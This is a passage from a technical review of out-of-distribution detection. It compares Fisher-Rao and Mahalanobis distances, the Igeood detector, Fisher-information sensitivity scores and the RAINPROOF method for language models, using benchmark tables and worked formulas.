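|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| Fisher-Rao distance | 0.98 | 2.61 | 5.59 | 12.05 |

The Fisher-Rao and Mahalanobis distances are nearly equal for small deviations from the class mean, but the Fisher-Rao distance limits the influence of a single extreme feature. Suppose one image has a single feature 10 standard deviations from the class mean, and another has 16 features that are each 2 standard deviations away. Ignoring correlations, their Mahalanobis distances are 10 and 8, while their Fisher-Rao distances are 5.59 and 7.45. The first image is therefore more unusual by Mahalanobis distance, and the second is more unusual by Fisher-Rao distance.

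Ignoring correlations is partly for convenience, because no closed formula is known for the Fisher-Rao distance between arbitrary multivariate Gaussians. It also makes the calculation more stable. A matrix's condition number indicates how much small errors can grow when a computer inverts the matrix. For the four layers of a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the full covariance matrices had condition numbers between about 300,000 and $3.5\times10^{21}$. Keeping only the diagonal reduced three of the four condition numbers to 1,000 or less, but the last layer's remained enormous.

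Gomes and colleagues also tested each feature for normality and found that the Gaussian model fit the earlier layers closely but the last layer less well. A newer Mahalanobis detector, *MM++* (2026), keeps the correlations between features. It scales all feature vectors to the same length and then applies shrinkage, an adjustment that makes the covariance matrix safe to invert.

### What the hidden-layer results owe to OOD data

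Gomes and colleagues compared the full Igeood method with an established Mahalanobis detector that estimates correlations between features. Both detectors compute one score per layer and use logistic regression to weight the layers. Igeood also includes the output-level sum score as an input to the regression.

The regression needs examples of unusual inputs. In one comparison, these were 1,000 images from the OOD test dataset, which were then excluded from testing. In the other, they were adversarial images made from in-distribution training data. The table gives average TNR at 95% TPR, in percent. Igeood+ is a version that makes additional use of the OOD images.

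| Classifier | Mahalanobis, OOD images | Igeood+, OOD images | Mahalanobis, adversarial images | Igeood, adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 76.6 | 92.6 | 75.9 | 77.9 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 67.2 | 90.2 | 60.4 | 70.9 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 93.3 | 98.0 | 93.7 | 92.2 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 82.5 | 91.6 | 78.6 | 77.3 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 70.4 | 86.4 | 57.4 | 65.1 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 96.8 | 98.9 | 96.3 | 93.6 |
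| Average | 81.1 | 92.9 | 77.0 | 79.5 |

Most of Igeood+'s 11.8-point lead over the Mahalanobis detector depends on OOD data. Switching from adversarial to OOD images adds 13.4 points to Igeood and 4.1 to the Mahalanobis detector, which widens the lead by 9.3 points, from 2.5 to 11.8.

The comparison is also uneven. Both detectors use the 1,000 OOD images to choose the layer weights, but Igeood+ also uses them to estimate the mean and standard deviation of that OOD dataset in every layer. It then measures how far each new image is from the Gaussian fitted to the OOD images, which makes it partly a detector for one known dataset. The main results don't include a Mahalanobis detector with the same extra information, so we can't tell from them how much the Fisher-Rao formula contributes.

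The comparison with adversarial images is more informative about unfamiliar data, and its results are mixed. Igeood does better on three of the six classifiers. It leads on average because it is 10.5 and 7.7 points ahead on the two CIFAR-100 classifiers. On the other four, it is an average of 0.9 points behind. Its AUROC on the CIFAR-10 ResNet is also lower, at 90.0% against 95.3%.

The ImageNet test by Rozumnyi and colleagues showed that distances between hidden features remain useful on current classifiers. This is only weak evidence for Igeood's Gaussian formula, which had a small average advantage when neither detector saw OOD data, and it is not evidence for the softmax distance.

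### How sensitive is the prediction?

Nguyen and colleagues use Fisher information without class centroids. They hold the input fixed and measure how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the network's weights. Training fits the weights to in-distribution inputs, so predictions for those inputs should be fairly stable. Training doesn't ensure the same stability for OOD inputs, and they found that predictions for OOD inputs are more sensitive.

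A summary of the paper by Nguyen and colleagues on the website PaperNotes gives the formulas and benchmark figures. A modern network has too many weights for the full Fisher information matrix, so the method considers only the last layer. That layer multiplies the vector of hidden features $f$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a constant for each class to get the logits. For a label $y$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to $W$ is

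$$\nabla_W \log p_y = (e_y - p)\,f^\top$$

where $e_y$ has a 1 in position $y$ and 0 elsewhere. The squared length of this gradient is $\lVert f\rVert^2\,\lVert e_y-p\rVert^2$. Averaging over labels drawn from $p$ gives the trace of the Fisher information matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries:

$$\mathrm{Tr}(F) = \lVert f\rVert^2\sum_{y} p_y\left(1-2p_y+\lVert p\rVert^2\right) = \lVert f\rVert^2\left(1-\lVert p\rVert^2\right)$$

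The first factor is the squared magnitude of the features. The second measures uncertainty and is 0 for a one-hot output and $1-1/C$ for a uniform one. The formula combines two signals that earlier detectors had used without a common explanation.

The trace is related to the softmax distance. If each last-layer weight changes independently at random with a small standard deviation $s$, the squared Fisher-Rao distance between the old and new outputs is about $s^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ on average. The sensitivity score therefore describes very short distances on the same sphere where Igeood measures longer ones.

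The two approaches can disagree because the trace has no reference distribution for each class. Suppose two images have feature vectors of the same length, and a ten-class network gives both a ship probability of 0.99. If the remaining 0.01 is all on truck, the uncertainty factor is 0.0198, and if it is spread over the other nine classes, the factor is 0.0199. The trace barely changes, but the sum score with one-hot centroids differs by 12% of its range. The trace also ranks a tie between two classes (factor 0.5) as more suspicious than an output of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) (factor 0.34), while the sum score ranks them the other way round. A centroid distance can detect that an output mixes an unlikely pair of classes, but it doesn't reflect the magnitude of the hidden features, because the softmax output doesn't contain it.

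### From a product to a sum

Multiplying the two signals lets a weak one suppress a strong one, so an overconfident prediction can hide even a very unusual feature vector. For example, an OOD image with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 has an uncertainty factor of 0.002, while an ordinary image with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a factor of 0.18. For the two images to have the same trace, the OOD image's feature vector would have to be about 9.5 times as long as the ordinary image's.

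Nguyen and colleagues try to improve the score in two stages. The first stage ignores weight changes in directions that do little to separate in-distribution inputs from OOD ones. It finds the main directions in which the training predictions vary for the outputs, and the directions that best separate the known classes for the features. The trace over these directions is still the product of an uncertainty term $U$ and a magnitude term $M$.

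The second stage treats the signals as coordinates of a product manifold, a space built by combining several independent spaces. Squared lengths from these spaces add up, as in Pythagoras' theorem, so the score becomes a weighted sum of $U$, $M$ and a residual that measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the chosen directions. The residual is useful because OOD features often don't fit the directions that separate the known classes.

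The weights need no OOD data. Each is set so that its signal varies as much as $U$ does on in-distribution inputs:

$$|\lambda_M| = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(U)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)}}$$

The residual's weight follows the same rule. The construction explains why a sum is natural if the signals are independent, but it doesn't prove that they are. They are probably somewhat dependent, because the network computes the probabilities from the same features that determine $M$.

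The sum scores better on the benchmark. The table gives AUROC in percent for ViT-B/16, an ImageNet vision transformer. ViM, an established detector, also adds a feature residual to information from the logits, and GradOrth uses gradients.

| Detector | ImageNet-O | iNaturalist | Places365 | SUN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 91.7 | 97.9 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 92.3 |
| Igeood | 91.7 | 97.9 | 87.3 | 90.3 | 91.8 |
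| Trace, all directions | 89.0 | 96.9 | 86.3 | 88.6 | 90.2 |
| Trace, chosen directions | 90.1 | 97.3 | 86.9 | 90.2 | 91.1 |
| Additive score | 92.6 | 98.8 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
| GradOrth | 93.2 | 99.0 | 89.8 | 93.2 | 93.8 |
| ViM | 92.3 | 98.9 | 90.8 | 93.3 | 93.8 |

Igeood does better than both product versions and worse than the additive score on every test set. On average, it is half a point behind energy. In the 2023 comparison by Dadalto and colleagues, however, Igeood was far ahead of energy on another ViT-B/16 classifier. The PaperNotes summary does not specify which version of Igeood the researchers ran, so we can't tell from this result how well the output-level score works.

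The additive score is competitive but does not beat the best alternatives on average. Its success supports using the wider geometry, especially combining hidden features with uncertainty. The plain trace, which is closest to the geometry of softmax outputs, was the weakest detector in the table.

Other work supports the idea that local behaviour can reveal OOD inputs. Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, used the Fisher information matrix to find the weight directions that most affect predictions on training data. They compressed the matrix to make the calculation practical, and their detector matched or beat existing ones with less computation. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) extends the approach to generative models, which learn the distribution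 of the data.

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses a different local quantity, the trace of the feature Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives. In experiments, the trace was much larger for OOD inputs. The same result also follows from a theorem, which assumes that in-distribution data follow a mixture of Gaussians and that OOD data differ from in-distribution data by a rotation.

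### Text generators

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a softmax distribution over its vocabulary for each token. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) uses the distributions from a generated sentence to detect unfamiliar inputs without access to hidden layers. Piantanida also co-authored Igeood.

They don't use class centroids, because a vocabulary has far more tokens than a typical classifier has classes, and it is unclear what the classes of a sentence would be. They propose two alternatives:

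- **Distance to uniform.** The detector measures the distance from each next-token distribution to the uniform distribution, then averages over the sentence. It needs no reference data.
- **Distance to the nearest reference.** The detector first averages all the distributions for the sentence into one. It then compares this average with the corresponding averages for a set of training sentences and keeps the smallest distance.

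It matters whether a method averages the outputs before or after measuring distance. Suppose a model with a two-token vocabulary outputs (1, 0) and then (0, 1) for one sentence, and (0.5, 0.5) twice for another. Both sentences have the average output (0.5, 0.5), so the reference method can't distinguish them, but the uniform method can because it measures each step separately.

A large distance from the uniform distribution means that the model is confident. But the published rule for the uniform method flags inputs with a large average distance, and Darrin and colleagues describe that average as the model's uncertainty. Anyone reimplementing the method should check the sign, as with Igeood's sum score.

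The researchers tried the Fisher-Rao distance, divided by $\pi$ so that it runs from 0 to 1, and the Rényi divergence:

$$D_\alpha(p\parallel q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\,q_i^{1-\alpha}$$

The Rényi divergence has a parameter, $\alpha$, and approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it equals $-2\log\mathrm{BC}$, which ranks pairs of distributions in the same order as the Fisher-Rao distance.

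They tested translation models on closely related languages, such as Catalan for a model trained on Spanish, and on unfamiliar subjects, such as medical text. They also gave unexpected conversations to a dialogue model trained for specific tasks. The table shows AUROC in percent.

| Detector | New language | New subject | New dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, averaged over steps | 87 | 79 | 66 |
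| Energy, averaged over steps | 89 | 79 | 65 |
| Fisher-Rao, uniform | 93 | 81 | 76 |
| Rényi, uniform | 95 | 85 | 79 |
| Fisher-Rao, nearest reference | 88 | 81 | 76 |
| Rényi, nearest reference | 88 | 86 | 86 |
| Mahalanobis, hidden layers | 92 | 78 | 84 |

Fisher-Rao with the uniform reference beats MSP and energy in all three settings, so comparing whole distributions helps here. But Fisher-Rao never beats Rényi, and it is 10 points behind on dialogue when both use the nearest reference. The gap must come from Rényi using an $\alpha$ other than 0.5, because at 0.5 the two scores would rank every input identically. Darrin and colleagues found that values close to 0 worked better in the dialogue test.

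A low $\alpha$ gives more influence to tokens with low probability in the reference, much as GEN's small exponent does for unlikely classes. Rare tokens apparently carry useful information about a text's subject.

Fisher-Rao and Rényi raise average translation quality about equally when used to filter out suspicious inputs. Darrin and colleagues used a threshold meant to remove about 20% of in-distribution sentences and measured the remaining translations with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations. Average BLEU rose from 48.1 to 54.9 with Fisher-Rao and to 54.8 with Rényi, both using the uniform reference. The likelihood of the generated sentence, a simpler score, did slightly better, at 55.3. Filtering with MSP lowered BLEU on the OOD sentences from 30.8 to 26.7, because it tended to remove those the model had translated well.

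The choice of reference matters more than the choice of divergence for BLOOMZ, an instruction-following language model from 2022. The researchers asked it to translate German, which its base model had not been specifically trained on, along with languages it knew. The Fisher-Rao distance to the uniform distribution had an AUROC of 50%, no better than guessing, while the distance to the nearest training reference reached 70%. The Rényi divergence reached 58% with the uniform distribution and 71% with the nearest reference. The nearest-reference version is slower, taking about 90 milliseconds per input with Rényi, compared with 2 for the distance to uniform.

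Rainproof provides the most direct evidence outside image classification that Fisher-Rao distances between softmax outputs can detect unfamiliar inputs. It also gives a reason to try other divergences before choosing the Fisher-Rao distance, particularly when small probabilities contain useful information.
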